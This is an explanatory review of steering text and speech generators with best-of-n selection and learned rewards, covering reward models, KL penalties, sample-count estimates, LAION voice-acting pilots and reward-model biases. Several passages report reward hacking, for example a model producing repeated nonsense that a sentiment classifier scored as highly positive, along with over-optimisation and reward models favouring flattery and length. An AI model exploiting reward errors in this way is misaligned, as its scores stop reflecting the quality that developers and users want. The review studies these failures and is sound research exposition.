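# Steering generative models by selection and reward: methods, evidence and limits

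## How a model's outputs vary and how a reward can steer them

Generative models are computer programs that learn patterns from large collections of text, speech or images and then produce new examples. Users care about the manner of an output as well as its content. They may want a support message to sound warm, a line in an audiobook to sound frightened, or an illustration to look like a woodcut. Steering a model means getting such qualities more often or more strongly than the model would produce them by default. Two families of methods do this with a numerical score. One draws several outputs and keeps the one that scores best, while the other trains the model further until high-scoring outputs become common. Both took shape in research on language models in 2019 and 2020, and both depend on the fact that the same prompt can give a different output each time.

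### Sampling and temperature

A language model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and goes on to the next. The probability of a whole output y, given a prompt x, is therefore a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

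This rule gives every possible output some probability, so the model defines a probability distribution over outputs and generates text by drawing from it at random. Each draw is called a sample (or, for speech, a take). Many speech generators work the same way, using tokens that stand for short stretches of sound. Many image generators instead start from random noise and refine it into a picture, so different noise gives a different picture. In both cases, the prompt determines the distribution from which the output is randomly drawn.

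Temperature controls how widely a model's samples vary. The model gives each token a raw score, called a logit, and the program divides all the logits by the temperature T before turning them into probabilities. If three candidate tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at T = 1 are 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.5 the top token rises to 87% and the last falls below 2%, while at T = 2 the probabilities flatten to 51%, 31% and 19%. As T approaches zero, the program picks the top token every time, and all samples for a prompt come out the same.

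That last case matters for steering because selection requires outputs that differ. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) therefore used two temperatures. They set it to zero when they wanted one good summary, since zero had beaten higher values in their tests, and to 0.7 when they wanted many summaries to choose from. Temperature alone is a poor tool for steering because it increases or decreases all variation at once, including mistakes, and can't target a particular quality such as sadness.

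### Attributes, and three ways to change one

An attribute is a property of an output that can vary while the content stays the same. In speech, an actor can say "the train leaves at nine" calmly or through tears. In images, the same bicycle against the same wall can appear as a photograph or a watercolour. For text, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares two replies to someone panicking about a presentation. Both advise a little practice and some rest, but the blunt reply adds that the person should stop overthinking, while the warm one begins by acknowledging that the situation sounds stressful. The content therefore differs slightly between the two replies, and in practice it rarely stays exactly the same when an attribute changes.

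The easiest way to change an attribute of the output is to change the prompt. Adding a few words, such as "read this sadly", changes the distribution the model samples from. This works to the extent that training has linked those words to sad-sounding speech.

A second way is to keep the prompt and select among samples. In a procedure called best-of-n, the program draws n outputs, scores each, and returns the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its distribution, so the user can stop at any time with nothing to undo. However, every request requires n generations. Lambert notes that chat services often use related techniques in their "Pro" tiers, where they spend extra computation on a single answer.

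Training changes the model's weights, so every later sample comes from a new distribution. Most of the computation happens up front, and it can be large. One reinforcement learning run on the larger of the two models that Stiennon and colleagues tuned took about 320 GPU-days. Later methods such as DPO and GRPO simplify the training procedure. Any unwanted change that training introduces also persists, and it affects responses to requests unrelated to the attribute. A common way to combine the approaches is to select the best samples and then train the model to imitate them.

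### From comparisons to a reward

Selection and most forms of training need a reward, a number that measures how good an output is or how much of an attribute it has. A word count is enough to measure length, but warmth and sadness require judgement. Since a program may need to score thousands of samples, a learned model, called a reward model, usually replaces the human judge. It may be a classifier trained to recognise emotions, or a model trained to predict which of several outputs people prefer.

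Preferences became the usual data for learning a reward because absolute ratings caused problems. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, at first asked labelers to rate outputs from 1 to 10. Two careful labelers would use the scale differently, and ratings drifted during training as labelers got used to the changing samples. Asking which output is best avoids both problems. Choosing an output is also easier than writing an ideal answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stress this advantage for qualities like tone and politeness, where no single reply is correct.

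The standard way to turn comparisons into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It supposes that each output has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the gap:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose a reward model scores one take of a sentence 2.0 for sadness and another 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and the formula predicts that listeners will call the first take sadder 82% of the time. The prediction would be 50% if the rewards were equal and 95% if the gap were 3.

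Training uses people's choices to set the rewards. The reward model, usually a language model adapted to output one number instead of text, scores both outputs in a pair that a person has judged. Training tries to minimise the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the person's actual choice. The loss is 0.20 if the listener picks the first take and 1.70 if the listener picks the second, in which case the training step changes the two rewards much more, moving them closer together. After thousands of such pairs, the rewards reproduce people's choices about as well as the reward model allows.

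The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 10 to both takes' rewards leaves the prediction at 82%, so a reward of 2.0 means nothing by itself. Because people compare outputs for the same prompt, the data also don't set a common zero across prompts. This doesn't matter for best-of-n, which only ranks samples for one prompt, but judging whether a take is sad *enough* requires more than these rewards.

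A comparison also doesn't show why a person preferred one answer. Liu and colleagues take their running example from a public collection of human judgments. When asked who is president of South Africa, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The judge preferred the second answer, which was more up to date but also longer, more cautious and more courteous. We can't tell from a single vote which of these qualities mattered. A reward model trained on many such votes may learn to give higher scores to longer or more cautious answers when its developers wanted accuracy.

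### The first experiments

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI used reward to steer a language model's style in two of their four tasks. The model, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, continued passages from novels for 24 tokens. Labelers saw four continuations and picked the most "positive and happy" one or, in the other task, the most "vividly descriptive". The researchers trained a reward model on about 5,000 such choices per task, using the Bradley-Terry formula with four terms in the denominator, one for each option, instead of two. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model to earn more of that reward.

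In a test on 1,024 new passages, labelers preferred the tuned model to the untuned one 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for description. Raising the number of labelers' choices used for tuning to 20,000 brought no clear gain. The tuning used little data, and that data was noisy. On the sentiment task, two labelers picked the same continuation only 38% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

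The result has two limitations. First, the judges came from the same labeling service that had supplied the training choices, so the percentages show that the model learned what those people liked, which is a slightly weaker finding than that the writing improved. Second, sentiment in a story is hard to separate from plot. In one passage, three characters walk up to a police constable. In an untuned continuation, somebody asks whether he can help, while in a tuned one the constable stands up and smiles, obviously pleased to see them. The tone became happier because the events did, so by the strict definition of an attribute, the reward changed some of the content.

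The same experiments show why steering by reward needs a limit. Researchers use KL divergence to measure how far steering has moved a model from the base model, meaning the model before any steering. KL divergence is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between each output's new probability and its old one. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose a speech model makes one take in ten sad, and steering changes only that share. Raising it to half gives a KL divergence of 0.51 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and making every take sad gives 2.3. The measure grows steeply when the new model often produces outputs that the base model almost never produced. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty for KL divergence from the reward, and adjusted the penalty's weight to hold the model near 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for description.

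They also tried leaving the penalty out, using a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon product reviews as the reward. Whatever the passage, the model then produced strings like "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive. This is reward hacking, in which the reward rises because the model exploits errors in the reward model, without the improvement the reward was meant to measure. The training procedure worked as designed. It optimised for high scores, and the classifier, which had learned from real reviews, gave meaningless scores to text unlike any review. Even with the penalty in place, labelers preferred a model trained with a reward learned from human judgements of the stories themselves over the one trained with the classifier in 77% of passages.

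The KL penalty keeps a model's outputs close to ordinary language, but it does not ensure that the reward favors the right text. In one case, a coding bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Together, the reversals trained the model to write fluent text that labelers would rate lowest. The labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit passages very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent.

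The other two tasks were summarization, where the labelers were the weak point. After tuning on 60,000 judgments, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labelers preferred this to human-written summaries, apparently because copied sentences are quick to check and rarely false. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier study, returned to summarization with larger models, closer supervision of labelers and nearly 65,000 pairwise comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. A model with 1.3 billion parameters tuned on this feedback beat the human-written summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries.

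The tuned models also wrote longer summaries than people had, and the reward model was biased toward length. When a human editor improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the edited version higher less often than people preferred it. After a statistical correction for length, the preference for the larger tuned model's summaries over the human ones fell by about five points, to roughly 65%, so length explained some of the gain but not most of it.

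Stiennon and colleagues ran best-of-n as a side experiment, drawing up to 2,048 summaries for a post and keeping the top scorer, mainly to see how well different scores tracked quality as selection grew stronger. Selecting by ROUGE, an older measure that counts words shared with a reference summary, stopped helping sooner, and at a much lower quality, than selecting by the learned reward. At the same average reward, people judged summaries from best-of-n and from reinforcement learning about equally good, but the trained model had moved further from its starting point in KL divergence. When training optimized heavily against an early reward model, people tended to like the resulting summaries less the higher that model scored them.

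Lambert traces the line from these papers to InstructGPT in 2022, then ChatGPT and the leading language models since. Learning from preferences is now one of several training stages. Much of the recent growth has come from training on mathematics and code, where a program can check whether an answer is right. No program can check in the same way whether a reply is warm or a voice sorrowful, so training for these qualities still requires a learned reward. Lambert regards some over-optimisation of learned rewards as unavoidable.

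## Finding out whether the model can already produce the wanted output

If none of the takes of a line sounds frightened, best-of-n can't return a frightened one, however good the reward. So it is worth measuring how often the base model already gives a suitable output before building a reward or planning a training run. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, a theoretical analysis of selection, stresses the importance of "coverage", roughly how much probability the base model gives to good responses.

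### How many samples it takes

Suppose each sample has probability p of being suitable. It then fails with probability 1 − p, and all n samples fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

P(at least one suitable sample) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 95% and solving gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is close to 3/p when p is small.

| Chance p per sample | Samples for a 50% chance of success | Samples for a 95% chance of success |
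|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 2,995 |

Whether 2,995 samples is too many depends on the job. The nonprofit LAION has trained a 4.55-billion-parameter speech generator for voice acting. According to LAION's research log, *MOSS-TTS-Local 4.55B Voice-Acting*, generating and scoring one take requires about 1.1 seconds on a single data-centre GPU. At that speed, 29 takes need about half a minute and 2,995 need most of an hour. A studio might accept an hour for one line in a film trailer, but an audiobook of 5,000 lines would need more than 4,500 GPU-hours at 2,995 takes per line.

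The formula requires independent draws from one distribution. Best-of-n meets that condition because every answer comes from the same initial distribution (Yu, Di and colleagues, 2026, *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*), so the three-hundredth draw has the same odds as the first. Each draw needs a different random seed, the number that starts the program's random choices. *Directing a speech model* (Schuhmann, 2026), a technical report on LAION's voice-acting models, found that reusing a seed gave byte-identical audio.

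### Estimating the chance from a pilot pool

One can estimate p by drawing perhaps 50 samples with the same prompt and sampling settings and counting how many are suitable. The count requires an absolute standard, which a reward learned from comparisons doesn't supply. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) points out that best-of-n may therefore return the least bad of many poor options. It proposes letting annotators reject every candidate, so that the reward model also learns the threshold for an acceptable output. In a pilot of 50 takes, a person can judge suitability by listening to them all.

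A small pool gives only a rough estimate. If 5 takes out of 50 are suitable, the estimate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 21%, and the number of takes n needed for a 95% chance of getting a suitable one ranges from 13 to about 70. If none of m takes is suitable, p could still be as high as about 3/m, which is 6% for 50 takes. Concluding that p is below 1% therefore requires about 300 takes with no suitable one among them. Schuhmann's rule for comparing settings on the speech model is at least 30 takes per setting, because differences between groups of 8 were mostly noise.

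Each prompt also needs its own estimate. Suppose a model gives a suitable output 20% of the time on half the prompts and never on the other half. The average is 10%, for which the table lists 29 samples. With 29 samples per prompt, the model will almost always produce a suitable output on the first half and never on the second, so the overall success rate will be about 50% instead of 95%.

An automatic scorer can make the count too high or too low. If a scorer passes every suitable output but also 1% of the unsuitable ones, and p is 0.001, a pool of 1,000 will contain about one real success and ten false ones, so selection will probably return a false one. Schuhmann's project with vocal bursts (non-verbal sounds such as sighs, sobs and gasps) had the opposite problem. Its checking program couldn't recognise 26 of 77 kinds of burst even in recordings of real people, but a second judge, Google's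 Gemini model, confirmed 19 of those 26 in generated clips. A count of zero is therefore weak evidence that the model can't produce an attribute until the scorer has passed a test on real examples of it.

### What pilots showed on a speech model

Users of LAION's model supply the words of a line and a written direction for how to perform it. In one pilot, LAION tested whether a higher temperature would produce better takes. It used six prompts that called for vocal bursts, with 50 takes at each temperature from 0.7 to 1.7. LAION scored each take by multiplying its intelligibility by a rating of how naturally the burst blends into the speech around it. Intelligibility was derived from the word error rate, the share of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong, and the rating came from a small learned model.

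The best take scored 0.69 at a temperature of 1.0 but only 0.61 to 0.63 by 1.7. The averages of the top 3, 5 and 10 takes also peaked at 1.0. LAION concludes that the extra variety at high temperatures consists of garbled takes, with no occasional excellent ones. The figures support the claim about excellent takes better than the claim about garbling. Average intelligibility fell only from 0.94 to about 0.92 at the highest temperatures, and its minimum, 0.86, came at the lowest temperature. Bursts became more common, rising from 22% of takes at 1.0 to 35% at the top of the range. The best temperature therefore depends on what counts as a suitable take, since someone who only wants an audible sigh or gasp somewhere in the line would need 13 takes at 1.0 but 7 at the highest temperature.

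A second pilot compared deliveries. LAION wrote 30 acting prompts, half of them emotional human scenes and half fantasy characters, and generated 50 takes of each. Using the same score, the quiet and grieving prompts came out far ahead:

| Prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| Whispering zombie | 0.52 |
| Mourning | 0.46 |
| Heartbreak | 0.44 |
| Whispering orc | 0.40 |
| Triumphant pride | 0.09 |
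| Joyous goblin | 0.08 |
| Cheerful troll | 0.07 |

Intelligibility was high for all 30 prompts, between 0.85 and 0.98, so nearly all of the gap comes from the burst rating. This rating measures bursts such as sobs and laughs, and its training data included clips without any burst as examples of zero. Grief comes with sobs and shaky breaths, but a troll can sound cheerful without laughing and so score near zero. LAION nevertheless treats the rating as a measure of expressiveness and concludes that shouting ruins expressiveness. The rating is also imprecise, since on new clips it correlated at only 0.50 with the labels it had learned to predict, which came from Gemini and not from human listeners. The pilot gives good reason to expect natural-sounding bursts in whispered and mournful lines, but it doesn't show how often the troll sounded cheerful.

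For emotion itself, Schuhmann reports scores from a classifier trained to recognise emotions in speech. The scores are standardised, so zero is average and one unit is one standard deviation. With a prompt alone, a second version of the same model averaged +0.80 for sadness and +0.34 for fear, but −0.37 for anger and −0.51 for amusement. An automated search through differently worded prompts had also failed to bring out anger or amusement.

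Selection can still work when the average is below zero, because it needs only an occasional take that is far above average. Suppose single takes scatter around these averages with a standard deviation of 1, and a take is suitable if it scores at least +1. Then 42% of the sadness takes and 9% of the anger takes qualify, and a 95% chance of success requires 6 samples for sadness and 34 for anger. If someone asks for a stronger emotion and the threshold rises to +2, the numbers become 25 and about 335, so a low average adds more samples at the higher threshold.

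Other results from the same project make the contrast between sadness and anger less certain. In a later comparison, Schuhmann found that a well-written prompt beat added weights trained specifically for anger, and that amusement did best with a neutral prompt. Another automated search, documented in LAION's *Anger* and *Sadness*, reversed the order. Without added weights, the winning anger prompt scored 0.20 and the winning sadness prompt scored 0.00, the same as a neutral instruction. That search used a different score, averaged over only 8 takes, and evolved the wording together with the strength of the added weights. The zero for sadness therefore shows only that one prompt depended on those weights, and other prompts may not. These figures also all depend on a learned scorer, because nobody has run a listening study on these models. The safest reading is that the pilots measured particular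 combinations of prompt, model and scorer, and did not establish that the model can do sadness but not anger.

### Rewording the instruction

If p depends so much on the prompt, the easiest remedy for a low p is a better prompt. LAION's *How to prompt MOSS-8B into extreme emotion* tested how much wording alone can achieve on a larger sibling of the model, with 8 billion parameters. The study crossed 6 emotions with 20 styles of instruction and 3 emotional texts, with 4 takes of each combination, for 1,440 clips. The styles included the bare name of the emotion, stage directions, shouting cues, the language of an acting coach, and a neutral instruction as a control. A classifier scored each clip for the requested emotion.

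| Emotion | Best emotional wording | Its average score | Neutral instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | Ask for the emotion to escalate | 2.84 | 1.95 |
| Sadness | Ellipses and exclamation marks | 2.36 | 1.87 |
| Anger | Rule out the opposite ("not calm, not measured") | 3.38 | 3.09 |
| Joy | Ellipses and exclamation marks | 3.29 | 3.05 |
| Disgust | Stage directions in parentheses | 1.41 | 1.38 |
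| Surprise | Ellipses and exclamation marks | 2.17 | 2.31 |

For surprise, no emotional wording scored higher than the neutral instruction, and for disgust only one did, slightly. This is probably because the texts were already emotional. An angry line read under a neutral instruction scored 3.09 for anger, which left little for an emotional instruction to add. Schuhmann's tests on the smaller model are consistent with this, since several qualities that seemed to belong to the voice turned out to depend on the written line.

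Even the gains in the table are probably too large, because each average rests on 12 clips and each winner is the best of 19 wordings. If all 19 worked equally well, the top one would still be expected to beat the true average by about half the standard deviation of single-clip scores. The 0.89-point gain for fear is the most likely to hold up in a repeat with more clips. Pooled over all six emotions, asking for escalation also scored highest on an index that combined the target emotion with energy, volume and expressiveness, and repeating the emotion word many times scored lowest. Loudness was only very weakly correlated with the target emotion (0.09), so a prompt that makes the output louder doesn't necessarily make it angrier.

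Selection keeps only the high-scoring takes, so the average is the wrong measure for comparing wordings. The escalation wording had the highest average for fear, but the best fear take that LAION lists for it scored 3.40, against 3.92 for the neutral instruction and 4.43 for ellipses and exclamation marks. With only 12 clips per wording, these best scores are mostly chance. A proper test would draw a larger pool for each of the two or three leading wordings and count the takes above the threshold. A program can also propose the wordings, as in LAION's *Evolving director instructions for character voices*, which used 4,845 clips to search over instructions for ten character types.

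The position of a cue can matter more than its wording. LAION compared four versions of the 4.55-billion-parameter model and detected a vocal burst in 8% to 15% of takes when the cue was only in the direction, and in 37% to 61% when it was in the spoken text. A 95% chance of at least one burst therefore requires 4 to 7 takes with the cue in the text, compared with 19 to 36 with it only in the direction. But the model sometimes read the bracketed cue aloud. In a separate test of one version, moving the cues into the text raised the word error rate from 7% to 37%. LAION therefore recommends keeping cues in the direction, at least when every word has to be right.

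### Adding examples or a reference, and when to train

Speech models often accept a reference recording as well as a written direction, but in LAION's test, adding an expressive reference lowered the scores. Across 7,199 clips, covering 17 reference voices, 4 emotions and 2 languages, the average score on intelligibility and burst naturalness was 0.14 with a reference and 0.33 without. Keeping the best of 50 takes raised these scores to 0.39 and 0.71. Many of the references were monsters or cartoon characters, and scores varied widely between clips. The best reference, an old dragon, reached 0.66 with the same best-of-50 selection. The test shows that imposing an unusual voice can make good takes rarer. A recording of an ordinary speaker in the desired mood might work better, and a pilot pool of 50 takes would be enough to find out.

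Lei, Hsu and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Better-$N$*, use written examples in the prompt to raise p before selection begins. Their method retrieves high-reward answers to similar requests from a stored collection and has the language model rewrite them in the format and style that the new task needs. The rewritten answers go into the prompt as examples, the model draws n new answers, and the reward determines which one is chosen. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.1 would reduce the required n from 299 to 29.

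Lei and colleagues report that the method gives better results at a fixed n and reaches a given result with a smaller n. The published scores include 88.7% on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), 54.4% on the harder MATH-500, and 43.9 on SORRY-Bench (a safety test). Without scores for ordinary best-of-n on the same model, we can't tell how much the examples contributed. The tasks covered mathematics and safety, so we don't know whether the method helps as much with warmth or formality, although examples are an obvious way to convey a tone that is hard to describe.

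Yu and colleagues study a procedure that works without a stored collection. It adds the model's own high-reward outputs to the prompt as it runs, so that later draws come from a better distribution than earlier ones. They treat the language model as a mixture of ways of answering, some better than others, and prove that plain best-of-n is suboptimal in that setting. Their procedure concentrates the remaining draws on the better ways of answering, but it needs an early draw that is good enough to build on.

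If neither wording nor examples raise p enough to make sampling practical, the remaining option is training. A very small p matters less for training, because the good samples only have to be found once. If one sample in a thousand is suitable, collecting 1,000 for the model to imitate would take about a million samples, or roughly 300 GPU-hours at LAION's speed. A failed pilot doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability, because it only covers the prompts that someone tried. But if hundreds of samples from several good prompts contain nothing suitable, the training examples will probably have to come from outside the model. Schuhmann's team trained a small set of added weights on emotion-heavy audio, and the average score for amusement rose from −0.51 to +2.50.

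## Building a reward for style or emotion

Developers can build a reward for an attribute in four main ways: measure the attribute directly, train a model to recognise or rate it, train a preference model on people's comparisons, or ask a general-purpose language model to judge it. Direct measurement covers the fewest attributes, but its scores have a clear meaning. The three learned methods cover more, but each can reward something other than the intended attribute.

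### Direct measurement

A program can count the words in a reply, time the pauses in a recording, or track the pitch of a voice. These measurements are quick to compute, repeatable and on an absolute scale, so a developer can ask for a reply under 50 words and check the result. They can also independently test models trained with other rewards. In *FlexiVoice*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used them to test a speech generator that takes a written style instruction and a recording of the voice to imitate. They requested 100 English samples at slow, normal and fast speeds and at low, normal and high pitch, then measured speech sounds per second and median pitch. Training raised the rank correlation between the requested and measured levels from 0.62 to 0.86 for speed and from 0.66 to 0.91 for pitch, although no reward had specifically targeted either.

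An accurate measurement can still leave out what listeners care about. In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025) trained a Korean call-centre voice with GRPO, mainly to reduce the share of characters that a speech recogniser got wrong. That share fell from 2.9% to 2.2%, but nothing in the reward favoured a lively melody, and the speech became nearly monotone. In blind comparisons, the voice's Elo rating fell from 1150 to 754, a gap at which listeners should prefer the original voice about 91% of the time.

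Preference training on 200 human comparisons per round worked better, reaching a rating of 1190 after two rounds. Its 40-point lead over the original voice is less certain, because it corresponds to a preference of only 56% and is based on 596 votes across nine systems.

### Classifiers and rating models

For attributes such as sadness, developers can train a model on labelled examples. A classifier gives the probability that a clip belongs to a category such as "sad", while a rating model estimates how strongly the clip shows a quality. Both work best when the attribute has a name, people agree on it, and the training examples resemble the outputs to be scored.

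Chen and colleagues' results show how much the last condition matters. Their reward was the probability an emotion classifier gave to the requested emotion, and they used the same classifier to measure success. On real recordings, the classifier recognised the labelled emotion 93.4% of the time in English but only 61.6% in Chinese. The table gives results for neutral sentences, generated without a voice recording to imitate. Human raters compared the emotional expression in each generated clip with that in a real recording, from −2 (much worse) to +2 (much better).

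| Language | Classifier accuracy before training | After | Human rating before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.4% | 97.4% | −0.12 | +0.91 |
| Chinese | 78.4% | 99.8% | +0.75 | +0.60 |

In English, human ratings improved along with the classifier's score, but in Chinese they did not rise even though the classifier's score rose by 21 points. The human test used only five clips per model for each task and language, so it could have missed a modest gain. Still, the classifier fails on more than a third of real recordings, so its score of 99.8% on generated speech is doubtful evidence that the speech sounds right.

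LAION's genuineness scorer estimates whether a clip sounds like a spontaneous moment or a rehearsed reading. It was trained on about 10,000 clips that Gemini had rated from 0 to 6, and Schuhmann reports a correlation of 0.77 with Gemini's ratings on 140 other clips. That test set had 20 clips at each level, which usually gives a higher correlation than a natural mix of takes, most of which are similar. Genuineness is also hard to agree on. Agreement between raters on an earlier version of the label was only 0.185, where 1 is perfect consistency, so Schuhmann's team gave that version little weight when selecting takes.

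In its temperature pilot, LAION used a scorer for the naturalness of vocal bursts. On a validation set of 110 clips, the best early version missed Gemini's 0-to-10 rating by 2.3 points on average. When LAION tried the same design on 275 clips from fresh recordings, the average error rose to 2.9 points and the correlation with Gemini's ratings was only 0.34. The current version, trained on roughly ten times as much data, has a correlation of 0.50, which means it accounts for a quarter of the variation in those ratings. It can roughly sort a large pool into better and worse takes, but it can't reliably choose between two good ones. Ratings in the middle of the scale are the least dependable.

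### Preference models and their biases

A preference model suits qualities that people recognise but can't easily define, but it can pick up side influences such as length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured five of these in text: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote answers to strengthen one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Four reward models then scored 100 pairs per feature, and three people judged each pair.

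The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, where random choice would give about 50%. The amount of a feature in an answer correlated with the reward models' choices at +0.36 on average and with people's choices at −0.12. Disagreement was highest for jargon and vagueness, at over 50%. The models also chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time and the list 89.5% of the time, but people mostly preferred the lists too, so disagreement there was only about 15%.

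The flattery results show why a reward model needs to match people's choices on individual pairs, not only on average. The reward models scored the flattering answer higher about as often as people chose it, but they disagreed with people on roughly 40% of the pairs.

The training data was part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, annotators chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had one, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time. The reward models turned that slight preference for jargon into a strong one. Bharadwaj and colleagues then added training pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature always lost. Average disagreement fell to 32.5%, with large improvements for vagueness and jargon but only 3.4 points for length. Disagreement rose slightly for lists and flattery, because the correction made the models penalize features they hadn't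 been overrating.

Newer reward models still have these problems. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that leading ones also favour the familiar phrasing of particular families of language models. A reward with this bias can push every output toward one house style. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias can shift optimisation pressure onto another, and that penalising length uniformly can remove useful information. Developers can find the simpler biases by comparing the reward with plain counts, such as the numbers of characters and paragraphs used in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026).

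### Language models as judges

A language model can judge without special training, because the developer describes in words what to look for. It can therefore handle an instruction such as "a tired detective hiding his relief", which no labelled dataset covers. The drawbacks are its cost and its biases. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, language models used as judges chose the flattering answer 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

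Chen and colleagues considered Gemini 2.5 Pro a reliable judge but too slow and expensive to score every sample during training, so they used a smaller audio model, Kimi-Audio, to judge whether each clip matched its instruction, yes or no. Its agreement with Gemini was between 0.60 and 0.65, on a measure where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0.5. Chen and colleagues call this solid, although it is closer to guessing than to perfect agreement. Training with Kimi-Audio still raised the model's score on an English test of complex style instructions from 71.7% to 79.3%, as judged by Gemini. A noisy judge can still improve a model because random errors in a reward tend to cancel out over thousands of samples, although a consistent bias does not.

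*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared judges and reward models on stories. Its benchmark, StoryRMB, has 1,133 human-verified cases, each with one preferred story and three rejected ones, so random guessing would pick the preferred story 25% of the time.

| Model | Type | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| StoryReward-Qwen | Reward model trained for this task | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o | Language model as judge | 66.3% |
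| ArmoRM | General reward model | 49.7% |
| Skywork-Reward 27B | General reward model | 32.7% |
| QRM | General reward model | 14.9% |

QRM's result is too far below 25% to be chance, so the model must have rewarded something that counted against a story in the benchmark. GPT-4o did best on cases decided mainly by fluency (73.3%) and about ten points worse on those decided by creativity or coherence. Existing models also did worse when the preferred story was by a human author, which suggests that they favour machine-written prose. StoryReward-Qwen, the only model to reach 75%, was trained on about 100,000 pairs of stories, many built from human writing.

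In most cases, four language models voted on the best story before people checked the result, which may give language-model judges an advantage. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges may do better. The benchmark covers plot and character as well as style, so accuracy on tone alone could be higher or lower.

Splitting the judgement into a list of criteria, called a rubric, makes a bias easier to see. A language model scores each reply on every criterion, and a statistical fit to preference judgements sets the weight of each criterion. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted such a reward to judgements that the language model Gemma made while following Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The constitution discourages flattery, but the fitted weight for flattery was positive. Because the weight was visible, the remedy was simply to restrict undesirable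 behaviours to zero or negative weights.

### Combining several rewards

A recording meant to sound angry must also be intelligible and sound like a person, so most projects combine several rewards. The scores need a common scale before they can be combined. Among LAION's 40 emotion raters, the one for interest gives a typical clip 2.08 and never outputs zero, while the one for infatuation outputs zero for 88% of clips. Schuhmann points out that a reward built on the raw scores would mostly have detected interest. The project therefore replaced each score with its percentile in a corpus of 3.1 million clips, but a later evaluation found that the percentiles were still not fully comparable.

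LAION's *MOSS-TTS-v1.5 8B* instead rescales each score within its group of 64 takes, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, and then adds the scores for target emotion, burst naturalness and genuineness. This removes the difference in units but can exaggerate trivial gaps. If the 64 takes range only from 2.00 to 2.05 for sadness, the top one still gets a full point. Chen and colleagues subtract the group's average and divide by its standard deviation, which also exaggerates small gaps when the takes are nearly alike.

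Once the scores are comparable, the formula that combines them determines how far a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on another. For a take that scores 0.9 on one measure and 0.1 on another, the simple average is 0.50, the harmonic mean that Shin and colleagues used is 0.18, and the product is 0.09. LAION's *Reproduce-and-Improve* takes a simple average of five measures, including similarity to the original voice and to the original length. A hard threshold allows no compensation, because the program discards every take below a minimum and ranks the rest by the other measures. Many rewards mix these forms. In Schuhmann's reinforcement learning runs, the reward was a weighted sum of emotion (40%), quality (40%) and vocal bursts (20%), multiplied by a factor that depends on the word error rate.

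A measure affects the ranking only if it varies between the candidates, so the weights alone don't show which measure decides the ranking. Schuhmann describes an eight-term score for choosing among assembled voice performances. The score correlated at 0.91 to 0.98 with its own intelligibility factor and at almost zero with genuineness. The term for peak emotion had reached its maximum in 92% of the performances, so it could hardly separate them.

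Reweighting the measures wouldn't have fixed that score. The score's ranking of spoken scenes correlated at only about 0.21 with the preferences of the judge that heard the finished performances, and even the best linear combination of all the available measures explained under 3% of those preferences.

### LAION's six reward variants

LAION compared six formulas on the same 24 pools of 100 takes, with one pool for each combination of six prompts and four voices. Each formula selected one take per pool. In the table, I is intelligibility (one minus the word error rate) and N is the burst naturalness rating from 0 to 10.

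| Variant | How it ranks the takes | Average N of winners | Word error rate | Burst detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | Shortlists 20% by I and similarity to text descriptions, then ranks by N | 3.94 | 13.0% | 62% |
| V2 | I × (similarity to the direction + N/20 + 2) | 2.79 | 2.2% | 67% |
| V3 | I × N | 5.32 | 25.3% | 54% |
| V4 | 12 × I + N | 3.69 | 5.2% | 62% |
| V5 | 10 × I + N | 5.06 | 17.7% | 46% |
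| V6 | Like V5, but drops shorter takes and those with I of 0.6 or less | 3.53 | 4.1% | 67% |

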